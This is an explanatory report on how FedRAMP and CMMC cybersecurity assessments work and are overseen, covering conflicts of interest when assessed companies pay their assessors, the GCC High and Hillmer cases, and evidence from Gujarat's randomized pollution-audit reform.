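A cloud service can change every day, so an assessment becomes less informative as it ages. FedRAMP deals with this through what it now calls ongoing certification. Every quarter, the provider must publish a report that covers accepted vulnerabilities, major changes, and security incidents and the lessons from them, and that lists the agencies using the service. A provider that does not meet the ongoing requirements can lose its certification, and agencies can then no longer presume that the assessment is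 adequate.

Changes between reports fall into three categories, according to a summary by Davis Wright Tremaine. Providers can make routine recurring changes, such as regular fixes for vulnerabilities, without telling anyone. An adaptive change is less regular but introduces no substantial new risk, and the provider must report it within 10 business days of finishing. For a transformative change, which could alter an agency's view of the risk, the provider must give notice 30 business days in advance, send final plans 10 business days in advance, and report again after completing and validating the change.

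Under the old process, significant changes waited for approval from a few overburdened agency security teams. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained in 2023 that this took four to 12 months. The wait was inconvenient and could harm security by delaying improvements. The new rules remove the delay by letting providers categorize their own changes. However, a provider in a hurry has a reason to call a transformative change adaptive, and agencies would then hear about it only afterwards. FedRAMP encourages providers to have an assessor review transformative changes in advance but doesn't require it.

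The deadline for a first report of an incident that affects federal data, or probably will, now depends on the severity and the class. It ranges from 15 minutes for serious incidents in Class D to one business day for minor ones in Classes A and B.

All this depends on providers reading FedRAMP's messages. FedRAMP (2026) reported in a July notice that its messages systematically failed to reach providers during a cybersecurity emergency in 2025 because inboxes and ticketing systems were badly maintained. It has since made a working security inbox a condition of certification, and it runs quarterly tests.

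Agencies have trouble keeping up as well. The May preview requires them to review every ongoing report, so an agency with 100 cloud services would have 400 reports to read each year. In June 2026 GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response for their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*). If large departments struggle with this, many agencies are probably relying on findings without having read the updates.

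### When the shared finding is wrong

Agencies that share an assessment also share its mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a review has a 20% chance of missing a particular serious flaw, and that 12 agencies want the service. If each agency does its own review and keeps the results to itself, an average of 2.4 agencies will miss the flaw. If all 12 rely on one review of the same quality, the average is still 2.4, but there is a 20% chance that they all miss the flaw, and otherwise none of them do. If the shared review is more thorough and has only a 5% chance of missing the flaw, the average falls to 0.6.

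Reuse therefore doesn't make undetected flaws more common, and it can make them rarer if some of the savings go into a better review. But when the review misses a flaw, it affects all the agencies at once. They also lose the chance that one of them will catch a flaw the other 11 missed and warn them.

Errors can spread further when services are built on other services. M-24-15 extends the presumption of adequacy to these combinations, so a faulty finding about a large hosting service can carry over into the packages of many smaller products that run on it. An agency might be exposed to the error without having chosen the hosting service. According to FedRAMP, the Marketplace has listed the outside services each product uses, and shown which are certified, since November 2, 2026. The May preview recommends, but does not require, that agencies review the packages of those underlying services.

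Corrections can spread through the same system. An agency must notify FedRAMP if ongoing reports raise concerns serious enough that the agency might stop using a service. If FedRAMP then imposes a corrective action plan, the plan appears on the service's Marketplace page. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the presumption of adequacy gives each agency a good reason to spend its time on other work.

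## How are CMMC assessors accredited and supervised?

Under the October 2024 CMMC rule (32 CFR part 170), a private organization, the Cyber AB, accredits the C3PAOs that assess Defense Department contractors. The department's CMMC program office sets the requirements, and a separate organization certifies the individual assessors.

The July 2026 suspension did not repeal the rule. In an August letter included in its *Press Releases*, the Cyber AB still quoted the rule's provisions as current and asked the department to change some of them.

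### Who checks whom

| Body | Its job | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The Cyber AB | Authorizes and accredits C3PAOs | The program office, through a contract; DIBCAC, for network security; other accreditors, through peer review |
| C3PAO | Assesses contractors and issues certificates | The Cyber AB; DIBCAC, for network security; the program office, for background risks |
| Assessor certification body | Trains, examines and certifies individuals | The Cyber AB |
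| Individual assessor | Tests contractors' safeguards | The certification body; federal background investigators |
| Contractor | Protects CUI | A C3PAO; DIBCAC, if the department doubts the result |

The Cyber AB is a Maryland nonprofit founded in January 2020 for CMMC. Since November 2020 it has held an exclusive contract with the department that can run for up to ten and a half years. The department pays nothing under the contract, but C3PAOs pay the Cyber AB application and activation fees, plus further fees for the right to offer assessments. The accreditor therefore earns money from the firms it supervises, and earns more when there are more of them.

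DIBCAC, the department's own assessment team, assesses the network of every would-be C3PAO and repeats the assessment every three years. It has also assessed the Cyber AB's network. Assessors learn where contractors' defenses are weak, so a break-in at a C3PAO could help an attacker against many companies. A candidate must meet all 110 requirements of Level 2 to pass. One candidate failed 23 of them in December 2022, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations to Perform Cybersecurity* (2025). Passing shows that a firm can protect its own network, but doesn't show that it can find faults in someone else's.

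The CAICO certifies individuals. At the time of the Inspector General's audit, it was a wholly owned subsidiary of the Cyber AB, which also supervised it. ISACA, an international association for IT auditors and security professionals, has since taken over the work, and the Cyber AB still authorizes the CAICO.

The department can also step in after a C3PAO has issued a certificate. Under the 2024 rule, the program office may investigate if it doubts a contractor's status, and the results of a DIBCAC assessment override those of the C3PAO.

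### Twelve requirements

A firm has to meet 12 requirements before the Cyber AB can authorize it. The Cyber AB checks ten of them. The firm must:

- apply and pay an application fee
- pass a business background check and a review of foreign ownership, control or influence
- attend an interview
- sign an agreement and a code of professional conduct
- pay an activation fee and show proof of insurance
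- set up an appeals process
- have a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead, either on staff or under contract.

The program office and DIBCAC check the other two, a second background check and the network assessment.

The business check is mostly about financial stability. The Cyber AB uses the credit-data company Dun & Bradstreet to score applicants on up to 15 factors, according to the Cyber AB's *Frequently asked questions*. It then interviews senior managers and confirms the owners' citizenship, with a more thorough review for public companies, global partnerships and employee-owned firms. To check people, the program office hires a company that uses AI to search watchlists, news reports and other sources for links to foreign adversaries, financial crime or cybersecurity fraud.

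### "Authorized" and "accredited" C3PAOs

An authorized C3PAO has met the 12 requirements and may assess contractors and issue certificates. An accredited C3PAO has also shown that it meets ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies. Contractors can hire either, and certificates from both count equally.

The 2024 rule gives assessment organizations a firm 27 months from authorization to meet ISO/IEC 17020, so one authorized in January 2025 has until April 2027. However, the Cyber AB's FAQ is inconsistent about when the 27 months begin. According to one answer, they begin at authorization, but according to another, they begin when the Cyber AB completes its own accreditation.

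Cybersec Investments was the first C3PAO to announce accreditation, in July 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Cybersec Investments Becomes First Accredited CMMC C3PAO* (2026). In November, Redspin (2026) still described itself as one of the first. By mid-August, more than 110 C3PAOs had certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025. Nearly all those certificates must therefore have come from firms that were not yet accredited.

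The Cyber AB is also supposed to meet ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors. Its contract originally set a deadline of April 30, 2023, which it missed. In November 2023, after someone complained to the department's hotline, the department moved the deadline to 24 months after the current version of CMMC took effect, which means December 2026 at the earliest. The head of the program office told the auditors that the first deadline had been set for the original, five-level version of CMMC.

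It is unclear whether the Cyber AB now complies with ISO/IEC 17011. Its undated web page, *General Accreditation*, describes it as still pursuing recognition. Under the rule, the Cyber AB can accredit C3PAOs only once it complies with the standard, so the accreditations announced since July suggest that it may have done so and not updated the page. Alternatively, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), an established accreditor, may have granted the first accreditations itself. ANSI's *What Is Cyber AB CMMC* says the Cyber AB hired ANAB in 2024 to help with assessments of C3PAOs and surveillance visits.

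ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026) announced in April that ISO had published a new edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for C3PAOs. The CMMC rule names the 2012 edition, which Cybersec and Redspin met. The new edition covers the use of AI and remote tools in inspections. The Cyber AB reads it as allowing AI to help an assessor but not to decide alone whether a contractor passes.

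### Assessors, conflicts of interest and appeals

People who want to assess contractors start as CMMC Certified Professionals, who may join an assessment but may not decide its results. To become a CMMC Certified Assessor, a professional takes further training and another exam. The 2024 rule also requires at least three years of cybersecurity experience, one year of auditing or assessment experience, and a recognized professional qualification. A lead assessor needs five years in cybersecurity, five in management and three in auditing or assessment.

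Everyone on an assessment team must pass a Tier 3 background investigation, the kind the government uses for Secret security clearances. The investigation takes several months. In August 2026, the Cyber AB asked the department to drop this requirement, arguing that assessors will see no CUI in most assessments and that contractors' staff handle CUI every day without such an investigation.

Each assessment needs at least three certified assessors. One leads the team, a second works on it, and a third, who must come from outside the team, checks the quality of the work. The Cyber AB wants to cut the minimum to two for all assessments, so that one person could assess a small, well-organized company and another could review the results.

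The rule bars a firm or person from taking part in a Level 2 assessment of a company that they helped prepare for CMMC within the previous three years. FedRAMP's equivalent bar lasts two years. C3PAOs must also sign a code of conduct that requires them to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, to report results completely, and to tell the Cyber AB about violations. A firm that breaches the code can lose its authorization. Staff and board members who leave the Cyber AB must stay out of CMMC work for a year.

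A contractor that disputes a result appeals first to the C3PAO that produced it. If either side disagrees with the C3PAO's decision, it can appeal to the Cyber AB, whose decision is final. C3PAOs that fail DIBCAC's assessment of their own networks appeal through a separate process. DIBCAC had no formal appeals process until November 2023, so it had to improvise one when the candidate with 23 failures asked to appeal in March 2023. The candidate listed the findings it disputed but sent no supporting documents, and DIBCAC upheld the result.

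### A Level 2 assessment, step by step

Suppose a small company makes valves for submarines from Navy drawings that count as CUI. The process below follows the 2024 rule.

The company first scopes the assessment by deciding which of its systems it must cover. The file server that holds the drawings, the engineers' computers and the firewall that protects them are in scope, but a payroll computer on a separate network is not. The machine tools that cut the valves often can't run ordinary security software, so the assessors don't test them against each requirement, but the company must still describe them in its security plan. A narrow scope makes the assessment cheaper, so the assessors have to make sure the company hasn't left out a system that handles the drawings.

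NIST breaks the 110 requirements into 320 assessment objectives. For example, the requirement to disable user accounts after a defined period of inactivity has two objectives, which are that the company has defined the period and that it disables accounts when the period ends. Assessors can read policies, interview staff and test systems. A company that fails any objective fails the whole requirement. It has up to ten business days after the active part of the assessment to produce further evidence, as long as the C3PAO has not yet delivered its report.

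In a Level 2 assessment, the company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, depending on how serious the gap is. The score can fall below zero. If the company meets every requirement, it gets final Level 2 status.

A company that scores at least 88 points can get conditional status and 180 days to fix its remaining gaps if, with a few exceptions, they are all in one-point requirements. If the valve maker's only fault is that it never defined an inactivity period, it scores 109 and qualifies. It would score 105 if it lacked only multifactor authentication, but it would get no certificate because that requirement is worth five points. A C3PAO must confirm the fixes within the 180 days, or the conditional status expires.

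The C3PAO uploads its assessment findings to eMASS, a Defense Department information system, and issues the certificate. Contracting officers see the company's status in another department database, but not the evidence behind it. The company must keep that evidence for six years.

A company's CMMC certificate lasts three years. One of its senior officials must affirm the company's compliance when it gets its status and every year after that.

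The assessment covers the company's systems at one point in time. If the valve maker significantly changes its network, it needs another complete assessment, according to the Cyber AB, even if its certificate has two years left. The Cyber AB argues that this discourages contractors from improving their security, and it wants C3PAOs to be allowed to assess only what has changed. FedRAMP is more flexible, since providers can make even the largest changes by giving notice and reporting afterwards.

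### What the Inspector General found

Between September 2023 and September 2024, the Inspector General's staff examined how firms became C3PAOs. They selected 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 21, 2023, and checked their application files against the 12 requirements. They also watched DIBCAC assess the networks of three candidates.

In its January 2025 report, the DoD Inspector General concluded that the department had not ensured that the process worked. Officials had made sure that the 11 firms met ten of the 12 requirements, but not that they had signed the agreement and code of conduct or had the certified staff.

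The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code for two of the 11 firms. Its chief executive suggested that the documents might have disappeared in a move to a new computer system in June 2022. The auditors said that without them, the Cyber AB could not enforce its right to end a firm's authorization for misconduct.

The problems with staff were more serious. For four firms, the Cyber AB had not verified that the quality control lead was certified. It had not strictly enforced this requirement because it did not believe the role needed technical skills. The program office said it had told the Cyber AB about the requirement, but only verbally.

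The Cyber AB also had a poor way of checking who worked for a C3PAO. If a firm named a certified assessor or quality control lead as an employee, the Cyber AB asked for the person's work email address and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format. This was its only check on seven assessors and ten quality control leads. An address can stay active after someone leaves, and it doesn't show what job the person does. The Cyber AB checked contractors better, by reading their contracts.

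DIBCAC made mistakes too. According to the auditors, it should have failed two of the three candidates over inactive accounts. One candidate had only two employees and had not defined how long an account could be inactive before being disabled. DIBCAC passed it on the grounds that the candidate would probably never need to disable either account. The other candidate disabled individual accounts after 90 days of inactivity but had no rule for shared group accounts. DIBCAC's parent agency conceded the first case but disputed the second, arguing that the candidate's cloud service did not allow group accounts. It gave the auditors no documents to prove this.

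The auditors blamed the failures on the lack of quality assurance over the authorization process. Instead, the department planned to rely on the Cyber AB's future compliance with ISO/IEC 17011. That was a weak answer because the Cyber AB was already authorizing firms but did not yet have to comply, and because the standard doesn't apply to the parts of the process that DIBCAC and the program office carry out.

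Eleven firms are too few to estimate reliably how common the missing documents were, but the email check was the Cyber AB's normal method and probably affected many of the other 37 firms. The audit did not show that unqualified people had assessed contractors. The auditors finished before C3PAOs began issuing certificates under the current rule, so their findings are evidence about how firms were admitted to the program rather than the quality of the assessments.

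### The recommendations and what followed

The Inspector General made ten recommendations. In the table, "resolved" means the department had agreed to act, or had proposed an adequate action, but had not yet proved that the work was done.

| Recommendation | Reply | Status in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up quality assurance for the whole authorization process | ISO/IEC 17011 and oversight of the contract are enough | Unresolved |
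| Confirm that every C3PAO has signed the agreement and code | The Cyber AB now has them all | Resolved, still open |
| Make certification of quality control leads a formal requirement | The 2024 rule requires a certified assessor from outside the team | Closed |
| Verify those certifications at every C3PAO | To be checked when firms are reauthorized | Resolved, still open |
| Check employment records at new C3PAOs, and at existing ones (two recommendations) | The department can't require staff to be permanent employees | Unresolved |
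| Recheck all 12 requirements at reauthorization | The process is already the same; the contract will spell it out | Resolved, still open |
| Make C3PAOs report relevant changes immediately | The contract will require timely notice | Resolved, still open |
| Clarify the requirement on inactive accounts | NIST's wording already covers groups | Unresolved |
| Retest that requirement at every authorized C3PAO | DIBCAC will review 25% of its assessments from the past two years | Unresolved |

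The reply on employment records did not address the auditors' request. They had asked the Cyber AB to check whether people worked where the firms said they did and held the jobs claimed for them, which would not have required anyone to be a permanent employee.

The most important change required every existing C3PAO to be reauthorized before it could assess contractors under the current rule, which gave the Cyber AB a chance to catch earlier mistakes. At least one firm, NSF (2025), announced its reauthorization in January 2025. DIBCAC also told the auditors that it was creating a post for someone outside its assessment teams to review a sample of the teams' work. It is unclear whether the department ever carried out the five unresolved recommendations. GAO's March 2026 review of CMMC made only one recommendation, which was to plan for outside risks such as a shortage of assessors.

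### How the structure differs from FedRAMP's

No government official has to approve a C3PAO's certificate before it takes effect, so a C3PAO's mistake can directly affect a contract award unless the department has reason to investigate. Vetting C3PAOs is therefore more important than vetting FedRAMP's assessors, whose findings go to FedRAMP and then to an agency.

CMMC has stricter security requirements for assessors than FedRAMP does. It requires an assessment of each C3PAO's network. According to the Cyber AB, it also requires Tier 3 background investigations of assessors, which FedRAMP does not require for low- and moderate-impact services. FedRAMP requires more evidence that a firm can do the job. Firms need ISO/IEC 17020 accreditation from the start, and their teams take a practical test.

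The accreditors also have different interests. A2LA existed long before FedRAMP and could presumably survive without it. The Cyber AB was created for CMMC, which was its only program until recently. Since January 2025 it has also been the accreditation body for the Secure Controls Framework, a private cybersecurity scheme, but it still has a large stake in mandatory CMMC certification. When it told the department in August 2026 that there was "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification", it was also defending its own position. The argument may still be right, but the department needs other evidence for it.

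A CMMC certificate can be used for any Defense Department contract that calls for its level, as long as the contractor does the work on the certified system. Unlike a FedRAMP certification, it has no formal standing with civilian agencies. An assessment firm accredited for one program must qualify separately for the other, as the Secure Controls Framework warns companies looking for an assessor.

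The two programs overlap when a contractor stores CUI with a cloud provider. The provider then needs a FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level, or proof that it meets an equivalent standard set out in a 2023 department memorandum. The Cyber AB complains that contractors must work out for themselves whether a supplier counts as a cloud provider, and then whether its FedRAMP listing is valid. FedRAMP's 2026 rules have made a listing's validity harder to determine by replacing the Moderate level, which the CMMC rule still names, with a new set of classes.

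## How reliable are assessors whom the assessed company pays?

In both programs, the company under review chooses and pays its assessor. A company that dislikes a strict report can hire another firm next time, and an assessor known for strictness may attract fewer clients. Assessors also have a reason to be rigorous, because a firm that does bad work can lose the accreditation it needs to operate. But the accreditation body usually sees only a small part of a firm's work, while the client reads every finding. The rules against advising a client and then assessing it don't solve this problem, because a firm that has never advised a client still depends on that client's fees.

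The arrangement spares taxpayers the cost of assessments, and the General Services Administration also defends it on ethical grounds. The agency told the news organization ProPublica that the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. That is almost true by definition, because the conflict doesn't affect an auditor who always meets ethical expectations. It leaves open how many auditors meet them when a large client is unhappy.

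### Microsoft's GCC High

In March 2026, ProPublica published the most detailed public account of this kind of assessment going wrong. It covers Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. ProPublica used internal FedRAMP memos, emails and meeting minutes, and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors.

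Microsoft hired an outside assessor, as the rules required. The Justice Department then did its own review and authorized GCC High in early 2020, and the package reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moves between servers and where the service encrypts and decrypts it. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail. Microsoft said producing the diagrams for every service would be too hard, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where along the route the encryption happens.

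John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government on the matter, told ProPublica that the drawings were always missing something because no standard existed for them. But FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template describing the level of detail it wanted, which weakens this excuse.

According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, Microsoft's assessor, Coalfire, and its replacement, Kratos, told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that they too found it difficult or impossible to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to raise with a client or put in an official report. Kratos nevertheless recommended GCC High in its official assessment.

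Kratos stands by that assessment. It says it would never approve a product it could not fully vet, and that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. It does not consider its talks with FedRAMP a back channel, and Microsoft says it knows of no back channel. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

The account of what the two firms said comes from one unnamed person, so it deserves some caution. The existence of the confidential channel is better supported, because several people who had worked with or for FedRAMP described it. They said it had exposed problems the government might otherwise never have known about, but had also undermined the point of having independent assessors. By encouraging it, FedRAMP accepted that assessors would not always write down what they knew. An agency that read only the security package would not have seen these private warnings.

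FedRAMP also thought that Kratos should push Microsoft harder, and put Kratos on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. The plan is a rare public sign that FedRAMP has used its powers over assessors.

### Why FedRAMP approved it anyway

In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review. By then FedRAMP's staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but still did not have the diagrams. Conrad told the company it would have to start again if it wanted authorization.

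At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept the findings of the department and the assessor. Bergin later told ProPublica that because FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should raise any doubts about their answers with them, not with the client. This is a reasonable objection to the program's design, because FedRAMP gains little from approving assessors if it must redo their work. But the objection depends on the assessor's official report containing everything the assessor knew.

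FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team completed only two of GCC High's many services, Exchange Online and Teams, but it found fundamental problems, including with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them on time. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

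FedRAMP authorized GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions for continued oversight, and warned agencies about unknown risks in a cover report. According to the team's summary, FedRAMP authorized the product because a refusal would have affected several agencies that were already using it. FedRAMP had let agencies deploy GCC High during the review, and over nearly five years the product had spread through the government and the defense industry, including to the Cyber AB, which keeps its CUI there.

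Microsoft replied the day the investigation appeared. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting flawed and the review comprehensive and exhaustive. Lorimer wrote that long exchanges with reviewers are normal for a large cloud service, and that the authorization included a standard plan for dealing with the remaining issues. The reply does not mention the missing diagrams or the reviewers' lack of confidence.

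In ProPublica's account, the reviewers mainly complained that they couldn't tell whether GCC High was secure. The account does not show that the product was insecure, or that the assessor's fee caused the approval. The Justice Department took no fee from Microsoft and approved the product too. (Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025, and says there was no connection with the decisions on GCC High.) An assessor paid by the government would have lacked the same diagrams. The fee is more likely to have affected whether the assessor wrote "we could not verify this" in a report that the client would read and agencies would rely on.

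In an earlier ProPublica article, a former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos on several FedRAMP assessments compared Microsoft's role to "leading the witness". A provider knows its own system far better than the assessor does, so it can steer the assessor toward what it wants examined, even if someone else pays the assessor.

### A manager accused of deceiving assessors

Some clients may go beyond steering their assessors and mislead the government. On December 9, 2025, a federal grand jury in Washington indicted Danielle Hillmer, a former senior manager at the government contractor Accenture, for allegedly misleading federal agencies about the security of a cloud platform. The charges are two counts of wire fraud, one of major government fraud and two of obstructing a federal audit, according to the US Department of Justice's *Senior Manager for Government Contractor Charged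 in Cybersecurity Fraud Scheme* (2025). Prosecutors have not charged Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

Prosecutors allege that between March 2020 and November 2021 Hillmer hid the platform's deficiencies from outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during tests and demonstrations. In June 2020, an outside firm warned that the platform was not ready for FedRAMP's High level and had found more than 100 security controls and readiness requirements not properly in place, according to Washington Technology's *US charges former Accenture employee with misleading feds on cloud platform's security* (2025). Hillmer allegedly later submitted security plans that described missing safeguards, such as multifactor authentication, as fully implemented. In July 2021, a colleague wrote in a private chat that they had "dodged" the multifactor authentication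 problem for now, and Hillmer replied with a fingers-crossed emoji, according to the indictment as quoted by FedScoop.

Hillmer has pleaded not guilty. In the latest known ruling, an order of June 17, 2026 in *United States of America v. Danielle Hillmer*, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia refused Hillmer's request for a more detailed list of the alleged false statements. The judge noted that the government had handed over more than 17 million pages of evidence. The case was still awaiting trial, and the order gave no trial date.

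The order also identifies Kratos as the firm that found the missing controls. Kratos, which allegedly held back its doubts about Microsoft in its official report, therefore seems to have been frank with another client in the same year. The two accounts are compatible, because in both the assessor allegedly gave the bad news privately, to FedRAMP in one case and to the client in the other. An assessor that wants to keep its clients has good reason to tell them about problems before an official assessment. The difficulty is getting the same findings into a document that the government can use.

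If the allegations are true, the case also shows that a client can lie to an assessor no matter who pays. Direct access to the running system and interviews with staff without their managers present would help more than changing who pays. Prosecutors say employees repeatedly warned Hillmer that the platform was not compliant, so such interviews might have revealed the problem.

The obstruction charges matter to any program that relies on private assessors because they treat the assessor as a federal auditor. If the charges hold up in court, anyone who deceives a private assessor during a FedRAMP review risks up to five years in prison on each count.

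### What is known about self-assessment

Self-assessment, which CMMC has mostly relied on since July 2026, is often the fair comparison for client-paid assessors. It avoids the conflict of interest over fees but creates a more direct one, because the company judges its own compliance.

The Cyber AB described that conflict from experience in its August 2026 letter to the Defense Department. It had to meet the same 110 requirements as contractors, and it admitted that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" of the practice assessment it later paid for and of DIBCAC's official one. It explained that security staff report their results to company leaders, who may take each gap as a sign of poor work by the staff. The Cyber AB has an interest in discrediting self-assessment, but the admission is embarrassing enough to be credible. The admission also supports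 the use of assessors paid by the client. The practice assessment was useful because the Cyber AB wanted to find its faults before DIBCAC did and had no certificate to gain from a lenient result.

The same letter says that the department has empirical evidence that self-assessment does not work, and that contractors were misreporting their compliance. It cites no figures, so its claim is hard to weigh. DIBCAC's results would be the most direct evidence, because its assessors score contractors against the same requirements the contractors have already scored themselves on. Comparing the two sets of scores would show how large the errors are and whether they mostly favor the contractor. The Inspector General's 2019 audit found missing safeguards but did not compare them with self-reported scores.

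Two industry surveys published in August 2026 offer weaker evidence. CyberSheath, a security company that sells compliance services to defense contractors, sponsored one of them. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports its results. The 302 contractors surveyed gave themselves an average score of 51 out of 110, up from 33 the year before. But the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. Only 1% felt completely prepared for certification.

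Contractors answered in May, two months before the Pentagon suspended mandatory certification, so the suspension can't explain their doubts. They may have looked at their scores more carefully because outside assessors were due to start checking them in November. If so, the prospect of an outside assessment made contractors assess themselves more honestly, and the suspension has removed that benefit.

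The average score also shows that many contractors admit to large gaps. A company with 51 points is 37 short of the minimum for even a conditional Level 2 certificate. But the survey measured what contractors believe about their scores, and nobody checked the scores.

Kiteworks, which sells secure file-sharing software, sponsored the other survey. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described the two surveys as consistent. Both sponsors benefit when contractors worry about compliance.

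### The False Claims Act

The main legal check on self-assessment is the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can bring such cases on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. In 2021, the Justice Department started an initiative to use the act against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the initiative produced multiple corporate settlements in 2025, and it sees the Hillmer indictment as a sign of a new willingness to prosecute individuals as well.

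Suspending third-party certification did not reduce this risk for contractors. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) warned that the risk may even have grown, because the department now relies mainly on the scores that companies post about themselves.

The settlements are evidence that the government takes false assurances seriously, but they can't show how common those assurances are, because a case depends on someone noticing a false score and proving that the company knew it was false. The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment failed despite the False Claims Act. It seems right that the threat of liability was not enough by itself, since the act applied throughout the years in which the Department of Defense found contractors' assurances inadequate.

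Enforcement could also become harder. Federal courts were expected to decide in the second half of 2026 whether the act's whistleblower provisions are constitutional, according to Law360's *Top Gov't Contracting Cases To Watch In The 2nd Half Of 2026* (2026). Without those provisions, many insiders would no longer come forward because they would lose their financial reason to do so.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

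The strongest evidence on assessors paid by the companies they assess comes from outside cybersecurity. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

The system had safeguards that would be respectable by American standards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, and some auditors evidently did not take them at all.

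*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative with the regulator's help. About half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions were randomly assigned to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. The rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings closely matched these back-checks.

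Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran back-checks at a sample of the plants that still paid their own auditors, which let them compare auditors' reports with actual pollution under both systems.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors reported just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit in back-checks | 19% | 14% |
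| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, while the back-checks found that 59% did.

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the reformed one. Since the same firms reported differently under different incentives, the improvement can't just reflect better auditors joining the experiment.

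About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. The regulator had a record of acting on violations and had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment.

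Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks in a revised scheme dated January 2015, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. The experiment ran for only two years, so it can't show whether auditors and factories would eventually find ways around such a system.

### What carries over to security work

The incentives in Gujarat were much like those in FedRAMP and CMMC. Clients chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brought in business, and the result depended on a threshold that the client badly wanted to meet. Gujarat's auditors also had to follow certification rules and could lose their status, but these safeguards did little good while nobody was checking the auditors' readings. FedRAMP and CMMC rely heavily on the same kinds of rules.

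The measurements are less alike. Two engineers who competently sample the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, so a large and consistent gap is a sign of bad work. But competent security assessors can reasonably disagree about whether a network's monitoring is good enough. If the government docked an assessor's pay for every disagreement, assessors might learn to predict the second opinion instead of forming their own. Some security checks do have fairly definite answers, such as whether a company requires multifactor authentication or disables inactive accounts after the period it has set.

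Security assessors are also less interchangeable than the auditors in the experiment. The experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, and each visit took about a day. A FedRAMP assessment takes longer and may require staff who understand a particular kind of architecture. Random assignment among all recognized firms could give a complicated service to a team with no experience of similar systems. A program could choose at random from only the firms with suitable experience, but very few might qualify for the largest services.

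There may also be less to gain, because many of Gujarat's auditors appear to have invented readings, and nothing in the GCC High or Hillmer cases suggests that American assessors do that. Microsoft's assessors are accused of leaving their doubts out of the official record. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

Some evidence comes from credit rating, a field that depends on expert judgment. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This was not an experiment, but it suggests that payment by the assessed company can bias expert judgments as well as simple measurements.

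### Which remedies have the best evidence?

Re-inspection of a random sample is the first priority. It was part of the only package that anyone has tested experimentally, and some further, non-experimental evidence suggests that linking pay to the back-checks in the second year improved accuracy on its own. Re-inspection would also measure how often the programs' assessors are wrong, for which there is no figure equivalent to Gujarat's 29%. DIBCAC can already override a C3PAO when the department doubts a result, but a random sample would also catch errors that nobody had suspected. DIBCAC could start with the requirements that have clear answers, and re-inspect soon after the original assessment, before the network has changed much.

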